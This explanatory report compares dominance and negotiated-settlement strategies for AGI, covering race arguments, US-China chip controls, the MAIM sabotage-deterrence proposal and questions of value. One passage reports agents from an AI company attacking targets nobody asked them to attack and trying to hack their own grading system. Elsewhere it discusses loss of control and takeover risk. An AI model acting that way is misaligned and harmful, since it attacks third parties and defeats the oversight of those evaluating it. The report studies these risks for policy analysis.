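# Dominance or negotiated settlement: how states might approach AGI, and what each strategy assumes about value

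## The choice states face, and the terms used here

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A state that expects both itself and its rivals to build AGI soon has broadly two ways to prepare. It can follow a dominance strategy, racing to gain superiority that no rival can challenge and then keeping it. Or it can seek a negotiated settlement, in which rival powers keep shares of control through deterrence, treaty or joint institutions. Strategists, AI researchers and moral philosophers disagree about which is wiser. Their disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether anyone can win decisively and whether a deal would hold, and partly about what the future is worth to whoever controls it.

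A government's laboratories might expect to build AGI within three years, while its intelligence services think a rival is nine months behind. The government could put more money and chips into its own projects, drop the rules that slow them and cut the rival off from hardware, in the hope of finishing so far ahead that the rival never catches up. If this worked, it would gain nearly everything, but failure could mean that the rival wins, that the two go to war, or that somebody in a hurry builds a system nobody can control. The government could instead offer the rival a bargain in which both slow down, or both build together, and neither ends up ruling the other. A bargain gives up the chance of outright victory, and it is worth little if the rival cheats.

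In late 2026 the United States and China are partly seeking dominance and partly negotiating. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead and supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. It also reports that the two presidents agree that humans should take part in major military decisions. Formal talks have also begun. China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue on AI in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

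A government faces this dilemma only if it holds certain beliefs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing and identify four beliefs behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not can dominate them, that the nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that control, and that some other actor is already racing or probably will. A government that expects AGI to take forty years has little reason to hurry, and one whose rivals have no AGI project can take its time even if it expects to succeed next year.

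Before the policy debate began, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) made the general point that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. "Expect" is used here in its statistical sense, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, including defeat.

### Five terms

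Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the term AGI for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and able to pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. This report's definition is a little looser, requiring only that a system match "skilled humans" at "nearly all" work. A system would meet it if it could run a drug-discovery programme, draft a trade treaty and design a radar about as well as capable specialists. The exact threshold matters less than it may seem. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a system is worth racing for because of the power it confers, and that power might come from AI somewhat short of AGI or well beyond it.

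Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses similar wording. An example would be a system that did in a month weapons research that would take a national laboratory decades. However, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they set up therefore concerns AI in general, and its name is no evidence that either government is bargaining over superintelligence as defined here.

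A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every other actor. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A state would have such an advantage if it could disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons at once without suffering serious retaliation. Being richer or better armed is not enough. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia has nuclear warheads. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly" for this reason. A country might outclass its rivals in drones and cyberattack and still have to bargain with any that could destroy its cities.

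Whether such an advantage exists also determines whether "race" is the right word. A race has a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race. If AGI brought only growth and better weapons, the country that came second could catch up later or ally with others to restrain the leader, so losing would be much less frightening.

A share is the fraction of control over future resources that one party holds. If two powers equally divided the land, energy and industrial capacity that advanced AI makes usable, each would have a share of one half. This measure is a simplification, because real power does not divide smoothly. A state with a tenth of the world's computing capacity and a veto over how everyone uses the rest has more control than a share of one tenth suggests. But the measure is adequate for discussing whether states should gamble on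 dominance or negotiate a division, since that discussion requires some quantity to divide.

Lock-in occurs when a set of rulers, institutions or values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. For example, a dictator whose police and army consist of AI systems is protected from the usual ways dictatorships end, because these systems do not grow old, take bribes or refuse to fire on a crowd. The standard example in the governance literature is of this kind, such as the stable, global authoritarian regime in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Lock-in need not involve a tyrant. A constitution that protected minorities but could never be amended would also count, as would what the philosopher William MacAskill calls a "mistopia", a future that escapes catastrophe but settles permanently into something much worse than it could have been. The prospect of lock-in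 is a large part of what distinguishes this choice from earlier contests between great powers. Germany and Japan lost a world war in 1945 and were prosperous democracies a generation later, but a state that lost under lock-in could not count on a chance to recover.

### Two kinds of dominance

In its simplest form, dominance is rule by one state. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a version they call the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. This is narrower than world government, because other countries could keep their borders, taxes and parliaments and lose only the freedom to build frontier AI. It may not stay narrow, since a state able to enforce that ban on everyone could probably enforce others.

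The other form is lasting superiority of an allied coalition. American advocates of racing often describe their goal this way. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the race as one for "the United States and its allies" to win, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI progress reportedly found readers in Washington policy circles, wrote that the survival of "the free world" was at stake. A coalition has some of the attractions of a settlement, because several governments hold power and can restrain one another. It also has some of the difficulties, because its members must agree on who hosts the computers, who may use the strongest models, and for what. If one member's laboratories have the only copies of those models, its allies depend on its goodwill, and the coalition's superiority could become that member's alone without anyone planning it.

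Neither form determines what the winner would do next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that a victorious democracy might leave other countries largely alone or might use its position to spread and entrench liberal democracy. It might also stop being a democracy, and Barnett and Scher include authoritarian power grabs at home among the failures a national project would have to avoid.

### Three kinds of settlement

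The term "negotiated settlement" also covers deterrence without agreement, which requires no negotiation. Each power refrains from bidding for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage any attempt, so control stays divided. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposed version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Under agreed limits, states accept restrictions by treaty or a similar agreement and submit to checks. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring dangerous AI work and stopping it on demand. A "Halt" is the decision to use that machinery to impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has good reason to think progress can safely resume, which might take decades. A government could support building an Off Switch but oppose a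 Halt.

Joint control means rivals build or govern the technology together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a consortium modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states jointly fund and run. In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a series on what an international project to develop AGI should look like, with a companion essay on AGI and world government.

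Deterrence and agreed limits both work by preventing or at least delaying superintelligence, so they roughly preserve today's balance of power and leave open who gets what afterwards. Partners in joint control have to settle that question at the start, because they intend to build the system and somebody will have to decide what it does. Barnett and Scher concede that their own preferred scenario, a halt, leaves the question open, and they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

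The risks also differ, at least in the judgment of two analysts who favour a halt. They rate the danger of war as high under mutual threats of sabotage and low under a halt, and the danger of losing control of AI as middling under the threats and low under a halt. They rate the American national project as high-risk for war, loss of control and harmful lock-in, but low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors, since one government would keep the technology to itself. These ratings are not based on a model or data set. The analysts count the difficulty of bringing a halt about as a separate drawback, so their "low" ratings seem to describe a halt that already works. Still, the ratings vary enough that an argument for or against "settlement" in general may be true of one arrangement and false of another.

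A state can also decline to choose and instead leave AI to lightly regulated private companies. Barnett and Scher doubt this can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough militarily and economically.

### Two questions about value

Value curvature describes how the value a party places on an outcome changes as its share grows. A family without a home gains a great deal from its first house and much less from a second, so it would be foolish to bet its only house on a coin toss to win another. A charity that buys mosquito nets, however, may save about as many lives with its second million dollars as with its first, so a fair coin toss over a million dollars is neither good nor bad for it. If a state values control over the future as the family values houses, a secure half is much better than an even chance of everything. If it values control as the charity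 values money, the two are equally good, and slightly better odds would justify the gamble. One government may well have both attitudes, because keeping its own people safe and comfortable takes limited resources, while an ambition to spread its way of life across the world, or beyond it, could use any amount. On some views, value has an upper limit that no amount of resources can raise. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future might be, discusses bounded and unbounded views separately.

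Value convergence is the tendency of different people or powers to reach the same values after reflection, and to act on them. Suppose two friends disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. After ten years of reading, arguing and thinking about it, they may agree, or each may understand the other's view perfectly and still reject it. Even if both conclude that it is wrong, one may go on eating meat, which is why the definition includes acting on the values.

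MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask how far convergence will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational". Accuracy is a further requirement beyond agreement, because two powers could reflect for a century and agree on the same mistake. Their piece summarises a fuller essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which describes two routes to a very good future. In the first, most people come to share the right moral view and care about promoting it. In the second, only some do, and they get much of what they want by trading or compromising with everyone else. The essay treats the second route as more likely.

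A state deciding whether to race has less to lose from defeat if values converge, so that the rival's leaders and people would in time, through reflection, come to want much the same things as its own. This depends on the reflection actually taking place, and a regime that locked in its founding doctrine as soon as it won would prevent it.

### National interest and the good of the world

Whether a strategy is good depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the pro-racing view in terms of national self-interest, so that a nation should race if racing serves that nation. The claim that a nation morally ought to race is separate, and on a cosmopolitan view of morality it needs the further premise that the nation's victory would be much better for the world.

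The two standards can give opposite verdicts on the same policy. If a race offered the likely winner's citizens enormous wealth and security but carried a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone on Earth, a government that counted only its own people might accept those odds. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States were the likely winner, the other 96% would run the same risk, and most of them would have little claim on the benefits. The standards can also conflict when a country with a comfortable lead gives it up to make a halt possible. That would lower the danger for eight billion people, but the country's own citizens would lose benefits they would probably have won.

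Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the self-interested version because it is easier for an advocate of racing to defend, and they hold that their objections defeat the moral version too. This seems right for the objections about catastrophic risk, since the world as a whole bears more of that risk than any single racer does. It is less clear for a government convinced that its rival would tyrannise billions of people, because that government's moral reason to race is stronger than any reason of national interest. Rivals can each sincerely believe this of the other, and concern for all humanity would then lead both to race.

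## The case for winning the race outright

A government that fears its rival's victory has a well-developed argument for racing to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Its premises are that AGI is near, that it brings decisive power, that an authoritarian winner would be a disaster, that the rival will race whatever anyone else does, and that a comfortable lead buys time to make AI safe. The last premise addresses the worry that a state in a hurry might build something it cannot control.

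### The premises

Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He means systems that outperform Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models was helping to build the next. By September he thought this loop had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The premise that AGI is near looks stronger now than it did in 2024.

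The premise about power depends on numbers. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade, while robot factories produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also expects such a lead to let a country find an enemy's missile submarines and disable its nuclear forces before they can fire. The argument depends on this last claim, because a lead that left the rival's warheads usable would not be decisive.

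Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian victory would lead to lock-in, with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) permanently imposing its version of the truth. However, he does not assume that American values are the right ones. He supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies can notice their mistakes and change course. That is a reason to keep power divided, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to give one coalition power that nobody can challenge. Aschenbrenner does expect anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a terrible temptation to crush opposition, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition will restrain it.

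In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing flat out once its leaders grasped the stakes, and he argued that it could catch up. Chinese firms could make 7-nanometre chips, which were behind the state of the art but in his view good enough. On his figures, fabricating the processor accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Fabrication is therefore at most about 3% of the total, and tripling its cost would add about 6%. China had also built roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has altogether. It lacked the best algorithms, but he thought it could steal them because security at American laboratories was poor.

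He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good. Either could secretly start a crash programme, and each would expect the other to do so. He argues that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain them little. His pessimism about treaties therefore depends on his belief that a short lead is decisive. If it were not, cheating would gain less and an agreement would be easier to keep.

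The safety premise is that a state that races early will have time to be careful later. Suppose the leader finds, while building superintelligence, that it needs another six months to make its systems trustworthy. If it is two years ahead, it can take the six months and still be eighteen months ahead. Aschenbrenner describes this choice as "cashing in" part of the lead. If it is only two months ahead, stopping would put it four months behind, so it will probably continue and hope the systems are safe.

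### The coalition's offer

Amodei proposed a related strategy, which he called the "entente", in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, quotes the passage describing it in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) to argue against it. In the quoted passage, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. The remaining adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to fight a superior foe. Amodei compares this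 to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

This offer makes the strategy a mixture of dominance and settlement. The coalition intends to win, and it alone would hold military superiority, but it intends to share some of the benefits and hopes its last opponents will join by agreement. It offers them mostly income and very little control. A country that joined might get cheap medicines and rapid growth but have no say over the models that made them possible, and the coalition could later withdraw the benefits. Its people might be far richer while its share of control over the future stayed the same or shrank.

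Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with a deal. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation. The CCP would have to concede less under this deal than under Amodei's plan. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* reads the entente as a way to buy off autocracies and then help democratise them by using AI to defeat their censorship. A ruling party that read it the same way would think it was being asked to agree to its own removal, and might prefer to keep competing.

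Both offers also depend on the other side accepting that it has lost. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. The nuclear precedent that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both invoke only partly supports them. Access to civilian nuclear technology helped persuade many countries not to build nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union or China from building them, even though the United States began with a monopoly. A coalition that offers benefits might likewise win over most of the world but not the state it is racing.

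### Race policy in Washington

American officials have adopted the language of the race and some of its methods. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of its measures concern deregulation, data centres, electricity and persuading other countries to adopt American technology. A country could lead in all of these for decades without gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so the plan fits ordinary economic rivalry at least as well as Aschenbrenner's argument. Some members of Congress also favour the race. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports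 that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks are worried that China is eroding America's lead.

Chip controls are meant to hold the rival back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", an approach that tries to steer AI through access to computing power, and criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Anthropic has lobbied for the controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

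In early 2025, Amodei explained why he would not settle for equality with China. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he predicted a "bipolar" world if China obtained millions of chips. He doubted this world would stay balanced, because China could devote more of its talent and capital to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China did not get the chips, he expected a unipolar world, at least for a time.

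Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. It is uncertain how much time such rules gain. If Aschenbrenner's cost estimates are right, China could make do with large numbers of its own inferior chips, and the American lead would depend mainly on keeping algorithms secret. He acknowledged that the number of chips China could make was an open question.

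The administration has asked for much less restraint at home. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

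### Slowing by the length of the lead

The most notable change since 2024 has come from Amodei himself. The entente was to scale quickly, but in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

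Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Among other measures, he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic would start by voluntarily waiting 14 days.

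Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the September proposal. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the supporters. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed slowing down, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. Axios reported in December that after the November essay David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf favours regulation but makes a related complaint that the man proposing to set the pace runs the leading company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's position gives these criticisms some force. But they concern who would profit from the rules, and they do not show that the United States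 would lose its lead over China by slowing down.

Amodei still supports the dominance strategy, but at a slower pace. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports the September essay's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In November Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still opposed loosening chip controls. But in 2024 he wanted the coalition to make its adversary an offer after pulling ahead, and now he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while the race is still on. If that coordination worked, the length of the American lead would no longer limit how far either side could slow down, and the two countries would have a settlement by agreed limits, at least on safety.

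How much this matters depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thought in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting periods alone would gain less time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates their effect with a model of AI progress built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He makes the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. The rule would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A constant 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and Amodei would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially. Häggström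 (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing down when one ought to stop. He found the offer of 14 days worse than he had feared.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He differs from Amodei about what to try first, mainly because he thinks safety will take longer.

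### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark objects that the entente assumes the winner can control what it builds. He argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Companies have mostly trained chatbots not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them good goals. If nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" to distinguish it from an arms race, where the winner is at least better off than the loser. He adds that the entente would virtually guarantee that China raced as well. In that case, the premise that the rival will race anyway is true partly because of the strategy it is supposed to justify.

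He wants countries to push ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, while forbidding AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines must. The United States and China could each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. His case requires both governments to believe that AGI is unsafe, since one that expected to control AGI would be tempted to build it, but they need not trust each other's values.

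Amodei accepts part of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes training AI as more an art than a science and treats loss of control as a real risk. But he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable on general principles, and thinks careful developers can make the danger small. His defence of racing is weaker where he compares American and Chinese developers. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that projects linked to the CCP will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Yet the same essay describes agents from an American company attacking systems on their own initiative, and mentions similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

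Aschenbrenner answers the worry about control by arguing that a lead lets the leading country slow down. The country doesn't need to know how to control superintelligence when the race begins, as long as it has time to find out before the race ends. This is a good answer if the lead lasts longer than the work takes, but nobody knows how long the work will take, and Amodei's and Lifland's estimates differ by years. The lead must also survive espionage, because a country gains nothing by pausing for a year if its rival steals its models during the pause.

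Slowing down would also be difficult because individual companies decide how fast to go, and each company's lead over the next American company is much smaller than American industry's lead over China. A company that stopped for six months might lose its lead to a domestic competitor long before China caught up. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate, and he says that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and will need government support. The administration is providing little of that support, and tells companies to press ahead and police themselves.

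Even if a country manages to use its lead for safety, it can't use the same time to gain dominance. If a state is two years ahead and takes eighteen months to make its systems trustworthy, it has a six-month lead left, which might not be enough to disarm a nuclear rival. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively, so in that case the state could have both safety and dominance. But explosive improvement would also leave less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

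### What the argument leaves unsaid about value

The five premises show at most that defeat would be terrible. They don't address how good a future shared with the rival would be, so they don't show that winning outright is better than a settlement. To conclude that it should try to win outright, a government must also believe either that a shared future would lose much of what matters or that the rival would not really share.

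Suppose a race gives a state a 60% chance of sole control, which it values at 100, and a 40% chance of disaster, which it values at 0. Racing then has an expected value of 60. The state should race if it values a secure half of the future at 50, but settle if it values that half at 90. However, even a state that values a secure half at 90 should race if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will break the agreement and take everything, because settling then has an expected value of only 45.

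Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the belief that the rival would not share. He objects to a treaty because he thinks somebody would break it. The final deal he proposes leaves the CCP governing China, so he evidently thinks a world with room for both systems is tolerable once the other side cannot threaten his own. Amodei similarly doubts that a bipolar world would stay balanced. But in 2024 he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracy seemed to have won, which suggests that a permanently divided world would disappoint him even if it were peaceful.

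If a government is racing only because it worries about cheating, it should stop once inspectors can reliably catch cheats. But a government that thinks half the future is worth only half as much as all of it might keep racing even against a rival it trusted completely, if it thought its chances of winning were good enough.

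## The case for mutual deterrence by threat of sabotage

A plan to win the race to AGI has to account for how rivals might respond. A government convinced that its rival is months away from unchallengeable power could attack the rival's project instead of trying to outrun it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the expectation of sabotage would deter states from bidding for dominance.

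### Why a state would sabotage rather than wait

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is well behind. If the Americans keep control of it, they can use it to develop weapons faster than China can counter them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the Americans lose control, the system may kill or disempower everyone, including the Chinese. China therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and no single assurance can settle both fears. Proof that the system would obey its makers would ease the fear of losing control but make American domination more likely. A promise not to use the system for conquest would offer little reassurance, because nobody could enforce it once the system was built.

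China could wait and see what the Americans did with the system, but by then it might have lost the means to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the dangerous gap to open during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months at the start could become enormous by the end. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that people would supervise the work least during this period, so the risk of losing control would also rise. Countries with little chance of obtaining the technology first have even more reason to interfere, a point TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes about Vladimir Putin.

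A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before completion has less reason to start it. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could carry out the threat because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would rather spend on getting ahead.

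The Iran war has provided some evidence about physical attacks. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes how Iran's strategy of inflicting economic pain exposed the vulnerability of data centres. Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But neither country has nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Virginia would risk nuclear war, especially because the United States might not know that an incoming Chinese long-range missile was conventional, as Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

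### The escalation ladder and the rest of the strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to stop, and each further step shows that the threat is serious.

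The ladder works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to preserve that access. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider dangerous, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran a consumer chatbot. They would build large data centres away from cities to spare civilians. They would also avoid hardening their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and in time they would accept inspections. Each government would be deliberately leaving one of its most valuable industries open to attack by its main adversary, which would be hard to defend at home. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar exposure in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each other's warheads.

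Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because states can already spy on and cripple one another's AI projects, and have strong motives to do so whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. They also recommend that governments make this stand-off safer and preserve it as technology changes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the description with the recommendation. A reader could accept either without the other, for instance by expecting states to behave this way but dreading it.

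Delaney later put the chance that the description comes true at about 25%, by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's judgments, but by his estimates MAIM is a serious possibility, though not the default outcome.

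The strategy has two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence can restrain a state with data centres to lose, but it does little to stop a terrorist group from using someone else's model to design a virus. Nonproliferation addresses that danger by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness means staying strong without seeking a monopoly. It includes making AI chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, and using AI widely in the economy and armed forces. Competitiveness also supports deterrence, because a state that fell far behind would have more reason to strike early.

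Commercial competition can also undermine deterrence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI improves across many abilities at once. A model trained to be the world's best programmer will probably also be better at AI research. A country only trying to keep up commercially could therefore drift towards the kind of project its rivals had threatened to sabotage.

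### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAIM differs from MAD in ways that affect its stability.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the deterrer threatens | Destruction of the attacker's country | Delay or loss of an AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
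| How visible the trigger is | Sensors can detect a missile launch in time to respond | AI improves gradually, and partly in secret |
| How certain the response is | Very likely to succeed, since enough weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain, since developers can rebuild, disperse or hide |
| Whether waiting is safe | Yes, because a state can retaliate after an attack | No, because a state that waits may lose the ability to respond |

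The last difference matters most in a crisis. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait when it doubts a warning, because it will still be able to retaliate if the warning proves true. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before the danger arrives, on whatever evidence it has. Mazarr concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make first strikes a policy.

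Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption, and reply that it therefore does not need everything MAD needed. A government may hesitate to fund a project that somebody will probably wreck, even if it could never prove who did it. MAIM also has to last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but the comparison does not show that preemption is stable. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the United States and Iran were at war within months of their writing.

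### Whether the threat would deter, and at what risk

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first major criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in the same month as the proposal. All three worked at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They argued that nobody could be sure when a rival's AI had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr recalls that they also argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack.

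Hendrycks and Khoja answer that misjudged attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence. A frightened state might strike with or without a doctrine of deterrence, and the ladder at least gives it a less drastic option to try first. Rules for sabotage could prevent a panic if states would consider it anyway, but otherwise the doctrine could encourage attacks that nobody was planning. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government expects sudden defeat. He says most reports describe Chinese experts as viewing the competition as gradual and caring as much about the spread and use of AI as about having the best model.

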